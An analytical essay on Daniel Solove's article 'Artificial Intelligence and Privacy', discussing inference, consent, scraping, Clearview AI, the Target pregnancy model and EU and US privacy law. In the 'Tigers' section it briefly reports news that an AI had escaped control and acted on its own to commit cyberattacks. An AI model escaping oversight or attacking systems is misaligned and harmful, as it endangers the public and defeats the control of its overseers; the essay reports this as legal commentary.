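# Daniel Solove's "Artificial Intelligence and Privacy": AI's challenge to privacy law

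## What does the article argue, and are AI's privacy problems really old ones?

*Artificial Intelligence and Privacy* is a 73-page law review article by Daniel J. Solove about how artificial intelligence affects privacy and how the law should respond. Solove is a professor of intellectual property and technology law at George Washington University. The article builds on a taxonomy he published in 2006, which treats privacy as a family of related problems with no single definition. The first draft dates from February 1, 2024, according to a notice on the legal research site beSpacific, and the *Florida Law Review* published the final version on January 1, 2025.

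Most of the law Solove discusses is European or American. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an organization to use personal data only if it has one of six legal bases. One is consent, which counts only if the person actively opts in. The GDPR also gives people rights to see, correct and erase their data, and requires organizations to keep records and assess risky projects beforehand.

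The United States has no general federal statute of this kind. Zeide (2025), in *Expanding the paradigm*, describes a patchwork in which separate federal laws cover health records, financial data and children's data, and the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, pursues unfair or deceptive practices elsewhere. California passed the first broad state law, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), in 2018, and by 2026 nearly half the states had followed, according to TeachPrivacy, Solove's training business. The common American method is notice and choice, in which a company posts a privacy notice and anyone who does not opt out counts as having agreed. Solove thinks both systems rely too much on individuals managing their own data, and that AI has made this hopeless.

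### The thesis and the roadmap

Solove argues that AI's privacy problems are "often not new," which allows that some may be. AI "remixes" the old problems "in complex and unique ways" and often threatens to take them to "unprecedented levels." He argues that existing privacy law falls far short of dealing with them, but that privacy law "properly conceptualized and constituted" would go a long way toward doing so.

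The article claims both that AI's privacy problems are old and that privacy law is the right tool for them. A reader can accept either claim without the other.

Most of the article is what Solove calls a roadmap. It opens with the basic approach of privacy law (individual control, or the regulation of harm and risk) and closes with oversight, including transparency, due process, audits, and penalties. In between, he follows personal data through an AI system from inputs to outputs. At each stage, he describes a practice that predates the current AI boom and then how AI affects it.

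| Stage | The older problem | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Companies scraped websites (copied data from them automatically) long before machine learning was popular | Developers have reason to scrape more often and more widely |
| Data generation | Firms guessed private facts from harmless ones; swindlers impersonated people | Software draws far more inferences; anyone can fake a voice or a sexual image |
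| Decisions about people | Employers and judges had biases, though some individuals broke with them | A single tool can spread one bias across a whole system |
| Data analysis | Cameras and trackers recorded more than anyone could watch | Software can search and summarize all of it |

Solove says he is not proposing a model law. He also takes no position on whether legislators should amend old statutes or write new ones, as long as they see the whole range of problems. This makes the article hard to refute in places, because he commits himself to less in a roadmap than he would in a bill.

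### The case against AI exceptionalism

Solove uses "AI exceptionalism" to mean treating AI as so special that one fails to see its privacy problems as existing ones, "just enhanced." He first argues against it by saying that the technology is old and that "AI" is mostly a new brand name for machine learning. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published the founding ideas of neural networks in 1943. Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, which the press hailed as a rival to the human brain, in 1957, and the term "machine learning" came into use in 1959. Funding was then scarce for long periods. Solove quotes the law professor Ryan Calo, who wrote in 2017 that nearly every technique in use had been "developed decades ago," and that computing power and training data had made the difference.

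AI developers affect privacy by gathering and processing personal data, which privacy law has covered for decades. Solove wants lawmakers to address these practices wherever they occur, not only once they cross some "magical line" into AI. People who run compliance programs make a similar complaint. In *How AI Relates to Privacy* (Solove, 2026), the consultant Amy Worley tells Solove that companies have split AI, privacy and cybersecurity into silos, although all three rely on the same stream of data.

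Solove therefore warns that a general AI statute may give privacy too little attention. Worse, its drafters may assume that privacy law already covers the basics and only needs a supplement. He compares this to adding a floor to a building with a bad foundation.

Solove draws partly on Frank Easterbrook, the federal judge who argued in 1996 that the internet no more needed its own body of law than horses did. There is no "Law of the Horse"; contract law covers the sale of horses and tort law covers injuries from their kicks. Solove calls Easterbrook "partially right." He agrees that legislators should not rush to pass specialized laws for a technology that will affect nearly every field. But he does not follow Easterbrook in ruling out special treatment, because AI may have features that call for it.

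The history of machine learning is the weakest part of this case, because an old technique can cause a new problem once it becomes cheap. Photography was about fifty years old in 1890, when Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis wrote the essay that founded American privacy law, partly in alarm at snapshots. The argument from subject matter is much stronger. If the harm comes from collecting and using personal data, rules about those practices are the natural place to start, however old the software is.

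### Two objections

Solove's introduction quotes Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law at Santa Clara University and thinks privacy law should not take on so much. In a May 2023 blog post, *Privacy Law Is Devouring Internet Law (and Other Doctrines)…To Everyone's Detriment*, Goldman argues that a taxonomy of privacy problems has no natural boundary, since almost any policy question touches privacy. As a result, he says, privacy experts end up deciding matters they don't understand and give privacy too much weight against other goods. His example is California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, which he regards as a censorship law that its backers have labeled a privacy law. In a scholarly article, *Distinguishing Privacy Law*, Angel and Calo (2024) similarly complain that the field now studies whatever courts or scholars describe as related to privacy, including consumer manipulation and algorithmic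 bias.

Solove barely answers Goldman in the article. In a separate essay in the *North Carolina Law Review*, Solove (2026) defends the taxonomy against Angel and Calo and, as he explains on his blog, also responds to Goldman. In the abstract, which the site Private Law Theory reproduces, he replies that his conception is neither boundless nor arbitrary, that his critics want to use the word "privacy" for purposes it cannot serve, and that they have not shown the approach leads to bad results.

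Goldman has a point about the topics at the edges of Solove's roadmap, which include malware, biased hiring tools and a scam in which criminals faked a daughter's voice and demanded a million dollars from her mother. Specialists in computer security, employment law and fraud know more about these than privacy lawyers do. The objection is much weaker for scraping, inference and surveillance, which are privacy problems on almost any definition. It also applies at least as strongly to a single AI regulator, who would need expertise in even more fields. Goldman himself wants privacy experts to be involved, but objects to their having the final say.

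Elana Zeide, of the University of Nebraska College of Law, looks like a witness for novelty. Zeide writes that generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or sound, magnifies existing risks "while also introducing new challenges." Earlier systems, in her account, found correlations within narrow tasks; generative ones produce material that people often cannot tell from human work. The specific risks she lists are these:

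- extraction of personal data from the web without consent
- leakage, where a model memorizes pieces of its training data and reproduces them, such as a name or phone number from an email
- inferences about people's traits and beliefs
- synthetic media, including voices cloned from a few seconds of audio and fake pornography that middle school children make of classmates
- bias
- the reduction of people to numbers

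Most of this is on Solove's list as well, and Zeide cites him throughout. She says generative AI "exacerbates" the six threats, which is nearly his thesis. She puts more emphasis than he does on harms that no individual could notice or sue over. For example, a hiring model can filter out candidates before anyone makes a formal decision, so they have no rejection to contest. She also stresses that models combine data across the sectors that American law regulates separately, which makes statutes about health records or bank records less effective. Of the threats on her list, leakage is the most likely to be new in kind. A company can delete a row from a database, but a trained model holds a compressed representation of its data, so nobody can simply find the row and delete it.

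An essay at Tech Policy Press argues more strongly that AI's privacy problems are new. It says American privacy laws and bills generally assume that harm comes from collecting, storing or disclosing identifiable information, and that people can reasonably anticipate how others will use their data. It argues that large general-purpose models undermine both assumptions. Solove would agree about the assumptions but say the problem began earlier, because the retailer in his main example was already predicting customers' pregnancies from their shopping in 2012.

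### When does more become different?

The article's discussion of police searches contains a better test of this dispute than either objection. Orin Kerr, a scholar of the Fourth Amendment (the constitutional limit on searches and seizures), argues that the amendment covers the government's access to communications, not its understanding of what it already has. On his view, police would not need a warrant to decrypt a file they already hold. Kerr points out that it would be absurd to require one for deciphering messy handwriting or understanding Hegel.

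Solove accepts that in easy cases, such as translating a note from French, police should not need a warrant. But Kerr's rule would also let them use AI to put names back on anonymized records, or to infer a great deal about someone's life from scraps they find online, because this too is only interpretation of data they already have. Solove compares the difficulty of drawing a line to the paradox of the heap, in which you take sand away one grain at a time and can never say exactly when the heap is gone. AI, he writes, amplifies the problem "to an extent that significantly alters the situation."

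If so, calling AI's privacy problems "just enhanced" supports Solove's argument less than he wants. A heap really differs from three grains, even though nobody can say where a heap begins, and an enhanced problem may likewise need a rule that the original did not.

Surveillance is an example. Solove borrows a distinction from the security technologist Bruce Schneier, who calls gathering data surveillance and analyzing it spying. Spying used to take people, and no government had enough of them to listen to every recording. As courts read it, the Fourth Amendment does little to limit what officials do with data once they have it. This gap mattered less when the shortage of listeners protected people, but AI removes that shortage. Much of the harm that comes through this old gap is new. That seems a more accurate version of the thesis than "the same problems, enhanced," and it keeps what is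 useful in Solove's position, since a lawmaker who looked only at the AI would miss the gap.

### Tigers

Some of the article's description of AI is out of date. Solove says that machine learning algorithms "are not actually intelligent," that AI is "essentially math plus data," and that such systems recognize patterns without gaining knowledge. That summary was contestable in early 2024 and is a poor guide to systems that now plan and carry out long tasks. Solove remains skeptical of grander predictions. In *The Absurd Discourse of AI*, Solove (2026) mocks half a century of announcements that the singularity, the point at which machines escape human control, is a few years away.

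Solove's claim that AI's privacy problems continue older ones does not depend on his dated description of AI. A more capable system still has to get personal data from somewhere, and it makes better inferences about people, so the amplification that worries him increases. But he did rely on that description when he argued that today's AI "is just a tool" and therefore remains the responsibility of its creators and users. He added that true intelligence would at least raise the question of the machine's own responsibility.

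Solove (2026) makes a stronger argument in *Tiger King vs. AI Tiger King*, his October 2026 response to news that AI had "escaped" and "acted on its own" to commit cyberattacks. He compares the developers to the owners of private tiger parks in the Netflix series *Tiger King*. If a tiger gets out and mauls someone, its keeper is strictly liable, which means the victim need not prove carelessness. The keeper is liable even though the tiger is not a tool and acts for reasons of its own. Solove is especially angry at a passage in Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, where the company warns that insurers may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident and that it may face large uninsured losses.

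In the article, "exceptionalism" meant the mistake of not seeing old problems in a new product. The essay uses the word for a privilege, saying that AI "evades rules that apply to nearly everything else." That is too sweeping as a description of the law. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Stanger and Schneier, 2026) describes how the chatbot company Character.AI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the suicide of a fourteen-year-old user. The company argued that the chatbot's words were speech that its users had a constitutional right to receive, and that product liability law did not apply because the company offered a service. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway accepted neither argument. This was an early ruling in one case, but the company did not get the exemption it asked for.

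The two meanings are connected, because people who believe that AI is unlike anything before it are more likely to agree that ordinary law does not fit it. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), Zephyr Teachout says that AI companies have asked for immunity from laws against collusion, preemption of state laws, and a regulator that handles only AI. Solove warned that a special regulator might distract from the foundations, and Teachout also sees it as part of the industry's attempt to escape existing law.

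The tiger comparison is still awkward for Solove. Strict liability for dangerous animals is an ordinary rule of tort law, and extending it to AI would be acceptable to Easterbrook. But Solove also cites the Big Cat Public Safety Act, in which Congress banned most private ownership of tigers. That is a Law of the Tiger, a statute about one kind of animal, and his only complaint is that it let existing owners keep theirs.

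## Why does Solove think people cannot control their own data?

Under most privacy laws, people have to protect themselves. A company describes what it does with personal data, and each person decides whether to accept it. Solove calls this task "privacy self-management" and calls the legal approach behind it the individual control model.

American notice and choice treats silence as agreement, unlike consent under the GDPR. Solove (2026) explains in *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* that the two approaches have grown closer. Nearly all the state laws still use notice and choice, but most now require opt-in consent for sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. Nearly all also give people European-style rights to see, correct, delete and transfer their data (Iowa leaves out correction). Solove thinks opt-in is far better than opt-out, but that both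 require too much of people.

### Time, expertise and consent

In 2008, Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated that reading every privacy notice would take a person more than 200 hours a year, or five full working weeks. The estimate predates most smartphone apps, so the figure is probably higher now. A language model can read a notice in seconds and point out unusual clauses, but reading time is only part of the problem.

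Even a reader who understands every word of a privacy notice may have no idea what the company could learn from the data. Solove argues that people would have to become expert data scientists and review the data that trained the algorithm to judge that risk. They also can't bargain over the terms, so someone who dislikes one clause can only refuse the whole service.

Solove calls consent a fiction, whether opt-in or opt-out. He cites a study in which making people click "I agree" beside a contract raised readership by only one percent. In 2023, the video-call company Zoom changed its terms so that users consented to its use of "Service Generated Data" for "any purpose," including training AI, and granted it a perpetual license to their content. Solove compares this kind of consent to a blank check because, with generative AI, even the developer doesn't know what all the uses will be.

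Zoom backed down once the public noticed. The episode supports Solove's view of consent, since people who clicked through the terms had agreed to almost anything. But it also shows notices are useful even when few customers read them, because one reader can alert the others.

### Other people's data

Even customers with expertise in statistics and unlimited time could not control their own data, because models learn from millions of people at once. Solow-Niederman (2022), in *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy*, argues that machine learning makes individual control unworkable, since companies can pool many people's data to make predictions about others. To understand why a model reached a conclusion about them, customers would need to see everyone's records, which the company can't share without violating other people's privacy.

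Some of the people affected never dealt with the company. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, gives the example of an AI system that infers something about a person from a friend's profile. Neither the GDPR nor American law clearly covers that person, and the company may have no way to contact them.

Solove's best evidence that the problem is older than AI is the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which lets Americans dispute errors in their credit records. Someone can remove a debt that belongs to a stranger with the same name, but has no say over how the scoring formula weighs debts. Credit bureaus can largely judge creditworthiness as they like, as long as they let people see and correct their entries.

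### The aggregation effect and the Target story

Holder (2020) defines an inference as information that one can reasonably predict from existing data. For example, someone who sees bright sunshine through the window might infer that it is hot outside. Solove uses the term "aggregation effect" for the way many small pieces of data reveal far more together than each does alone. If he is right about how powerful this effect is, people can't protect themselves by choosing what to share, because they can't tell which pieces matter.

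Solove's main example is the retail chain Target. According to The New York Times' *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (2012), Target's marketers asked the statistician Andrew Pole whether he could identify pregnant customers even if they did not want the company to know. New parents change their shopping habits, and competitors send them many offers as soon as the birth appears in public records, so Target wanted to reach women earlier, in the second trimester. Pole's model used purchases such as unscented lotion, vitamins and cotton balls.

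Vice retells a story that it calls "almost too good to be true." In the story, a man walked into a Target store outside Minneapolis, furious that the company had sent his high school daughter advertisements for maternity clothes. When the manager called a week later to apologize again, the man sheepishly admitted that she was pregnant.

Pole described the project on the record until Target told him to stop talking, so the model is well documented. The anecdote is less certain because it rests on an unnamed employee. The blog Make Marketing History (2016) quotes a critic who points out that the Times article implied, without substantiating it, that Pole's model had produced the mailing. A store that sends baby coupons to enough households will reach some pregnant teenagers by chance. Solove repeats the anecdote as fact, in his article and again in October 2026, but his argument requires only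 that Target set out to detect pregnancies that customers had not disclosed.

### How good are the guesses?

In his October 2026 essay *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law*, Solove cites a review of 327 studies of inference and reports that researchers used people's Facebook likes to infer drug use with 65% accuracy, political party with 85% and race with 95%.

Hinds and Joinson's review, *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?* (2018), is less alarming than it sounds. It found 327 papers that predicted at least one demographic attribute from online traces. Of these, 241 predicted gender and 157 predicted age, while only nine dealt with health, eight with religion and seven with sexual orientation. The count is also inflated, because 105 of the gender papers came from a single series of workshops where teams competed on the same datasets.

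The Facebook percentages match results in Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel's *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013). They used data from over 58,000 American volunteers, compressed the volunteers' likes into 100 or fewer underlying patterns, and fitted regression models to predict each trait. For yes-or-no traits, their percentages measure how well the model ranks people, not how often it classifies them correctly. Given one random Democrat and one random Republican, the model gives the Democrat the more Democratic score 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

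This makes a large difference for drug use. Only 21% of the 856 people in that sample took drugs, so a program that declared everyone drug-free would be 79% accurate without identifying a single drug user. A ranking score of 65% means the model does only somewhat better than chance. The party and race results are much stronger, though the 95% refers to telling African Americans from white Americans, not to identifying race in general. Solove's mistake is understandable, because Kosinski and colleagues themselves write of people "correctly classified."

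The less famous findings of the 2013 study of Facebook likes support Solove better. Liking "Curly Fries" was among the best predictors of high intelligence, for no obvious reason. Fewer than 5% of the users labeled as gay had liked an explicitly gay group, so the model had to rely on weaker clues, such as liking Britney Spears. People managing their own privacy would not have thought to hide either of these likes.

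Language models can make such guesses from ordinary writing. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight attributes, including location, income and occupation. Its first guess matched the labels 85% of the time. Human readers, not the users themselves, had supplied the labels, so the experiment shows that a model can replace a human investigator, at about a hundredth of the cost. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, matched pseudonymous accounts to profiles elsewhere. At best, their system found 68% of the true matches, and nine in ten of the matches it proposed were correct. The best older method found almost none. These results are good evidence for Solove's warning that AI would undermine laws that exempt data once a company has removed the names.

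Even an accurate model can be wrong about most of the people it picks out. Suppose 20 of a store's 1,000 shoppers are pregnant, and its model correctly flags 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 18 shoppers who are pregnant and 49 who are not.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnant | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Not pregnant | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

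The model is right about 949 shoppers out of 1,000, but only 18 of the 67 it flags are pregnant, or 27%. (Flagging nobody would be right 98% of the time.)

If the store only mails coupons, the 49 mistakes hardly matter. If an employer gets the list, all 67 shoppers may miss out on interviews, though most of them aren't pregnant. Kosinski and colleagues describe a worse case, in which an offer reveals or wrongly suggests to an unmarried woman's family that she is pregnant, and the family finds this unacceptable. A better model would stop flagging the 49 but would also flag the other two pregnant shoppers, so the store can't fix the problem by making the model more accurate.

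Most of the 67 would never find out. *Your Digital Doppelgänger* (2026), from a University of Minnesota law journal, explains that courts struggle to see any harm when nothing has been disclosed, and an inference usually stays inside the system that made it.

### A way around the rules

Companies can also infer information that the law stops them from collecting. Solove's example is the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, under which American employers may not "request, require, or purchase" genetic information about employees, with some exceptions. An employer that predicts a hereditary illness from shopping records has done none of these things. The act also bans discrimination based on genetic information, but it defines that as information about genetic tests and relatives' illnesses, so the ban probably doesn't cover a prediction either.

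Inference can also undermine data minimization, the rule that a company should collect only what it needs for a stated purpose. The rule protects people little if the company can deduce the rest. Solove proposes putting inferred data on "equal footing" with collected data.

Solove also considers a proposal by data protection scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt for a "right to reasonable inferences." Before drawing a high-risk inference, a company would have to show that the data is an acceptable basis for it, that the inference is relevant to an acceptable purpose, and that the method is reliable. People could challenge the inference afterwards.

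Solove thinks this would be an advance but "far from enough," because people still couldn't know or decide what companies learn about them. This is a good criticism of the right to challenge, since people can't challenge an inference they don't know exists. It is a weaker criticism of the duty to justify inferences beforehand, which falls on the company and requires nothing of the individual. That duty looks a lot like the kind of rule Solove says he wants. In the invented store, the reliability test would help the 49, and the test of acceptable purpose could protect the 18 as well.

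### What the law already covers

The article understates how far the law already covers inferences. Solove cites the CCPA's definition of collection, which covers buying, receiving and observing data but doesn't mention deducing it. But the act's definition of personal information expressly includes inferences a company draws to build a profile of a consumer. In March 2022, California's attorney general concluded that people may ask to see inferences a company generated itself. They can also ask a company to correct inaccurate information it maintains, wherever it came from. Solove's complaint does hold for the right to delete, which covers only data collected from the consumer.

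European law goes further. In case C-184/20, the head of a publicly funded Lithuanian body objected to an anti-corruption law that put officials' declarations of interests online, including the name of a spouse or partner. The EU Court of Justice ruled in August 2022 that a partner's name can indirectly reveal sexual orientation, so the GDPR's strict rules for sensitive data apply. In October 2024 the court held that an order for medicines from an online pharmacy is health data, even if it is uncertain whether the customer will take them. Such an order is similar to the vitamin purchases in the Target example.

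American states are moving the same way. Eric Null of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told StateScoop that many states define sensitive data as anything that "reveals" a trait such as religion or a health diagnosis. In a post on the two definitions, Solove writes that treating such data as sensitive is a growing trend in privacy law.

### The bind

Solove argues in his October essay that broader coverage does not solve the problem, because privacy law has problems whether or not it recognizes inferences. If the law ignores them, a company can infer someone's religion from their grocery purchases and avoid the rules on religious data. If the law counts them, grocery purchases become religious data and lotion purchases become health data. Almost all data is then sensitive, so the category no longer singles out the most dangerous data. Companies also can't comply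 reliably, because researchers keep discovering new inferences.

Solove had already argued in *Data Is What Data Does* (Solove, 2024) that the law should regulate harm and risk instead of kinds of data. In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* (Solove, 2026), he applies the same reasoning to states that have added neural data to their lists of sensitive data. He argues that a new category can't protect the mind because other bodily data also reveals what people are thinking or feeling.

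The problem Solove describes is real, and the EU Court of Justice made it worse in C-184/20. The essay oversimplifies when it says that the GDPR requires opt-in, since a company can often rely on its legitimate interests instead. But that basis is not enough for sensitive data, where a company needs explicit consent or one of a short list of exceptions. Each time the court reclassifies ordinary data as sensitive, it pushes companies back toward the consent that Solove considers a fiction. His own remedy has the same problem. If the law simply treats inferred data like collected data, people get longer notices and more boxes to click.

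However, the problem is much smaller if the law regulates what a company actually infers, rather than everything its data could reveal. Colorado has a separate category of "sensitive data inferences," such as deducing someone's religion from a visit to a mosque. A company must delete these within hours unless it has consent, according to the IAPP. In California, people have the right to limit a company's use of their sensitive data only if the company uses it to infer characteristics about them. Under rules like these, a shop could sell lotion without treating every receipt as a medical record, while Target's pregnancy model would still be covered.

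Such rules work best when a company builds a particular model and stores the results. A general-purpose language model can make a sensitive inference whenever someone asks for one, and there may be no stored record to see or delete. The Tech Policy Press essay argues that the law should therefore regulate the ability to make inferences, partly through mandatory impact assessments.

### What rights can still do

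*Inference, Abuse, and the Limits of Privacy Law*, in the *California Law Review*, argues that people fail to manage their privacy with data brokers (companies that trade in personal information) because the law has given them an impossible task, not because they use their rights badly. The same point fits Solove's whole critique.

Some of the work of controlling personal data is due to bad design, though. Californians can set their browsers to send an opt-out signal to every site they visit, and since January 2026 the state has let them send one deletion request to all registered data brokers. These tools don't help people foresee what can be inferred from their data, but they weaken the argument that people lack the time to control it.

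People can also use their rights to do things that regulators can't easily do for everyone, such as correcting errors in individual records. In a Federal Trade Commission study published in 2013, 5% of consumers had credit report errors serious enough that they might pay more for loans or insurance. Those people needed the errors corrected first, though the scoring formula may also be unfair. Individuals also bring cases that change the law for everybody, as the Lithuanian official did in C-184/20.

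People also differ in what they want. Kosinski and colleagues note that some customers would welcome a flood of vouchers for prenatal vitamins. An outright ban on pregnancy predictions would protect women who want secrecy but annoy those who want the vouchers. Even after showing how little people can hide, the researchers still hoped for a balance that individuals would control through more transparency and choice.

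Solove grants that privacy rights can be helpful "in some circumstances," but he objects to laws that rely on them so heavily. He would keep the right to correct a credit report, though he would not accept that right as a reason to leave the scoring formula unregulated.

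## May AI developers take personal data from the internet, and can it be removed later?

Search engines have used bots to copy web pages since the 1990s. Site owners mostly welcomed them because search engines sent visitors to their sites. Owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask that bots stay away, but compliance is voluntary. AI developers copy far more than search engines did and send sites fewer visitors.

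Solove's main example of scraping is Clearview AI, a startup that copied more than three billion photos from social media and other websites to build a face recognition tool for the police. It worked in near secrecy until a New York Times journalist exposed it. In *The Great Scrape*, Solove and Hartzog (2025) argue that scraping violates nearly every principle that privacy laws share, and Clearview violated most of them. It gave no notice and asked for no consent. It ignored the purpose of the original sharing by using photos posted for friends, such as wedding photos, to help police identify people. It took every face it could find instead of minimizing what it collected. People who deleted a photo from Facebook did not know that Clearview still held a copy.

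Scrapers also avoid the rules on sharing data. A company that shares customers' data with a partner usually has to vet the partner and sign a contract protecting the data. A scraper takes the data without signing a contract, so it has fewer duties than a partner would.

Regulators in France, Italy and Greece each fined Clearview €20 million. Britain's regulator fined it £7.5 million, but a tribunal held that British data protection law did not apply to a company serving only foreign police. Solove and Hartzog's account of the British case ends there, but a higher tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025. In the United States, Clearview has made the simpler argument that the data was already public, a defense OpenAI also uses.

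### Is exposed data still private?

This defense rests on what Solove calls the "secrecy paradigm," the idea that data is private only while it stays hidden. But someone may tell a support group about an addiction without telling their employer. People also rely on practical obscurity, which protects data that anyone could find but few people will. Solove and Hartzog give the example of taking out the trash in pajamas, which people do because they expect few neighbors to be looking. Scraping removes this protection by making scattered facts easy to find and combine.

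Solove's best precedent is the Supreme Court's 1989 decision in *Reporters Committee*. Journalists had asked the FBI for a man's rap sheet, its compiled history of his arrests and convictions, and argued that he had no privacy interest in it because the entries came from public records. The Court disagreed and saw "a vast difference" between records scattered across courthouses and police stations and a computerized summary in one place, which is the kind of summary a scraper builds.

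*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) helps Solove less. The police had obtained months of a suspect's location records from his phone companies, but Solove misdescribes the case as one about the movements of vehicles in public. The Court said that people keep some protection when they go out in public, which is the principle Solove wants. But only the phone companies held those records, whereas a scraper takes what anyone can open in a browser.

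Neither decision restrains a private company. *Reporters Committee* interpreted an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, and *Carpenter* limits the police. Legislators would have to write new rules to protect obscurity against scrapers, and those rules might conflict with the First Amendment. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted selling records of what doctors prescribe or using them for marketing.

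State privacy laws mostly exempt "publicly available information," but they disagree about what it is:

| State | What the exemption covers |
|---|---|
| Colorado | Government records, and data that people themselves made available to the general public |
| Connecticut | The same, plus data that the media have spread |
| California | All of these, plus data that someone else made available, unless the person had restricted it to a specific audience |

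Suppose a friend posts a photo of you on an open page. A scraper in California could claim the exemption, but one in Colorado probably could not, because you did not post the photo yourself. California's exemption does not cover biometric data collected without a person's knowledge, so a faceprint made from the photo would still be protected there.

Solove and Hartzog recommend the wording of a California bill that would end the exemption for data gathered by "automated mass data extraction techniques." This fits the idea of obscurity because a neighbor could still look at your photo, but a company that copied it along with a billion others would have to follow privacy law.

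### Guarding websites and public records

Solove also wants the law to require websites to protect their users from scrapers. A company that handed millions of records to strangers would break many privacy laws, and he sees little difference when it leaves the records where strangers can take them. Sites can limit how many pages one visitor opens, detect bots and block their addresses.

Solove writes that privacy laws generally don't require companies to protect personal data from scrapers, though this is less true in Europe. In November 2022, Ireland's regulator fined Meta €265 million after scrapers collected data on about 533 million Facebook users. Two years later, Germany's highest civil court held that users could claim compensation merely for losing control of their data in that incident.

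The duty also hinders people who investigate the platforms, because the same defenses keep them out. In August 2021 Facebook cited its users' privacy when it disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on its platform. Solove and Hartzog suggest letting platforms use the data they hold for harmless purposes if they open it to research and other uses in the public interest.

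Solove argues that the law should require governments to attach conditions when they release public records. He relies on *Los Angeles Police Department v. United Reporting* (1999). California released arrested people's addresses only to requesters who declared, under penalty of perjury, that they would not use them to sell anything. A publisher that sold such addresses to lawyers and driving schools challenged this rule, but the Supreme Court rejected the challenge, reasoning that the state was only denying access to information in its own possession. Solove concludes that governments may set conditions like these.

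Solove's reading is a little too confident, since the Court rejected only a challenge to the statute as a whole and left other challenges open. Conditions would also be hard to apply to bots, because they bind people who sign a declaration, and a bot can copy an open county website without signing one. The county would have to restrict access to its records, which would also inconvenience the citizens whom open records laws are supposed to help.

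### Scraping as a privilege

*The Great Scrape* goes further than Solove's own article. Solove and Hartzog would treat the mass scraping of personal data as a privilege, which a scraper could have only after showing that it serves the public interest. They offer four principles:

- Scraping should not create an unreasonable risk of harm to individuals, disadvantaged groups or society.
- Its benefits to the public should outweigh the risks and at least match the scraper's own gain.
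- The process for deciding which uses are legitimate should be fair, open and representative.
- Scraped data should keep the ordinary protections of privacy law unless they conflict unreasonably with the public interest.

A scraper could still make a profit, but workplace efficiency or smoother shopping would not be enough to justify it.

Clearview would have great difficulty passing this test, and the article even suggests that lawmakers might ban scraping for biometric purposes outright. Chatbots are much harder to judge because the same model helps a patient understand a diagnosis and a swindler write emails, and much of its everyday use is the kind of workplace efficiency that Solove and Hartzog exclude. They expect lawmakers to settle such cases through public deliberation, which is a lot to ask when even the developer can't list the uses in advance.

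"Artificial Intelligence and Privacy" rejects a total ban on scraping and accepts most of the arguments against strict rules. Nobody can get consent from everyone who appears on the web, so a consent rule would favor companies with billions of users, which can collect it with a button (though Solove thinks such consent is a fiction). Journalists and researchers need scraping to find out what platforms are doing. And if European law kept Europeans' data out of training sets, models would reflect the habits of people elsewhere. This last worry seems overstated to the extent that models can learn about European life from novels and encyclopedias instead of social media posts.

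Solove illustrates the competition problem with *hiQ v. LinkedIn*. hiQ scraped public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers analyses based on them. When LinkedIn tried to stop it, hiQ sued. In Solove's account, hiQ argued that the blocking was anticompetitive, the court agreed, and the case later settled.

This account leaves out how the case ended. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a temporary order that let hiQ keep scraping LinkedIn, without deciding an antitrust claim. The court doubted that copying public pages violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, and worried about information monopolies when it weighed the public interest. The Supreme Court sent the case back in 2021, and the Ninth Circuit reached the same result in April 2022. But that November the trial court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. hiQ then accepted a $500,000 judgment and agreed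 to stop scraping.

LinkedIn won under contract law after its argument under the anti-hacking law had failed. This supports Solove's point that terms of service are binding, not "mere suggestions." But contracts are a poor substitute for privacy law. They bind only those who agree to them, and in January 2024 a federal judge held that Meta's terms did not prohibit the company Bright Data from scraping public pages while logged out. Users also have no say in whether a platform enforces its terms, and the platform may prefer to sell access to the data.

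### Legitimate interests

In Europe, a developer needs one of the GDPR's six legal bases to use personal data, even if the data is public. Five of them fit AI training badly. Getting consent is not feasible, the developer has no contract with most people whose data is online, no law requires it to train a model, training is not needed to save anyone's life, and the basis for public tasks mainly serves public authorities. The sixth is legitimate interests, which Privacy International's *Large language models and data protection* also describes as the only basis that could apply.

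The three-step test requires that the developer have a legitimate interest, that the use of personal data be necessary for it, and that the rights and interests of the people concerned not outweigh it. Privacy International thinks indiscriminate scraping fails this test, partly because nobody who posted something before 2022 could have expected a company to train a language model on it.

Solove called legitimate interest, as a legal basis, "not at all assured," and in 2024 he had good reason. Italy's regulator had banned ChatGPT in March 2023 for lack of a legal basis, then let it return within weeks. The Dutch regulator held that scraping purely to make money could almost never qualify. Since then, the law has moved in developers' favor. In October 2024 the EU Court of Justice ruled that a commercial interest can be legitimate, in a case about a tennis association that had sold its members'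 details to sponsors.

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, accepted in Opinion 28/2024 that developers may rely on legitimate interests if they pass all three steps of the test. It told regulators to consider what people could reasonably expect, where the data came from and what safeguards the developer had adopted. The Board did not say that any particular model passed.

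In the first major court test, a German consumer association asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an emergency order to stop Meta from training AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users. The court refused on May 23, 2025. It found, provisionally, that Meta had a legitimate interest, that no milder method would work as well, and that Meta had reduced the intrusion, for instance by letting people opt out. Ireland's regulator, which supervises Meta, also let the training go ahead but asked for a later report on the safeguards.

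This is a limited precedent for scraping because Meta was using posts from its own platforms, so it could notify its users and offer them a form. A developer that scrapes the open web has no such way to reach people.

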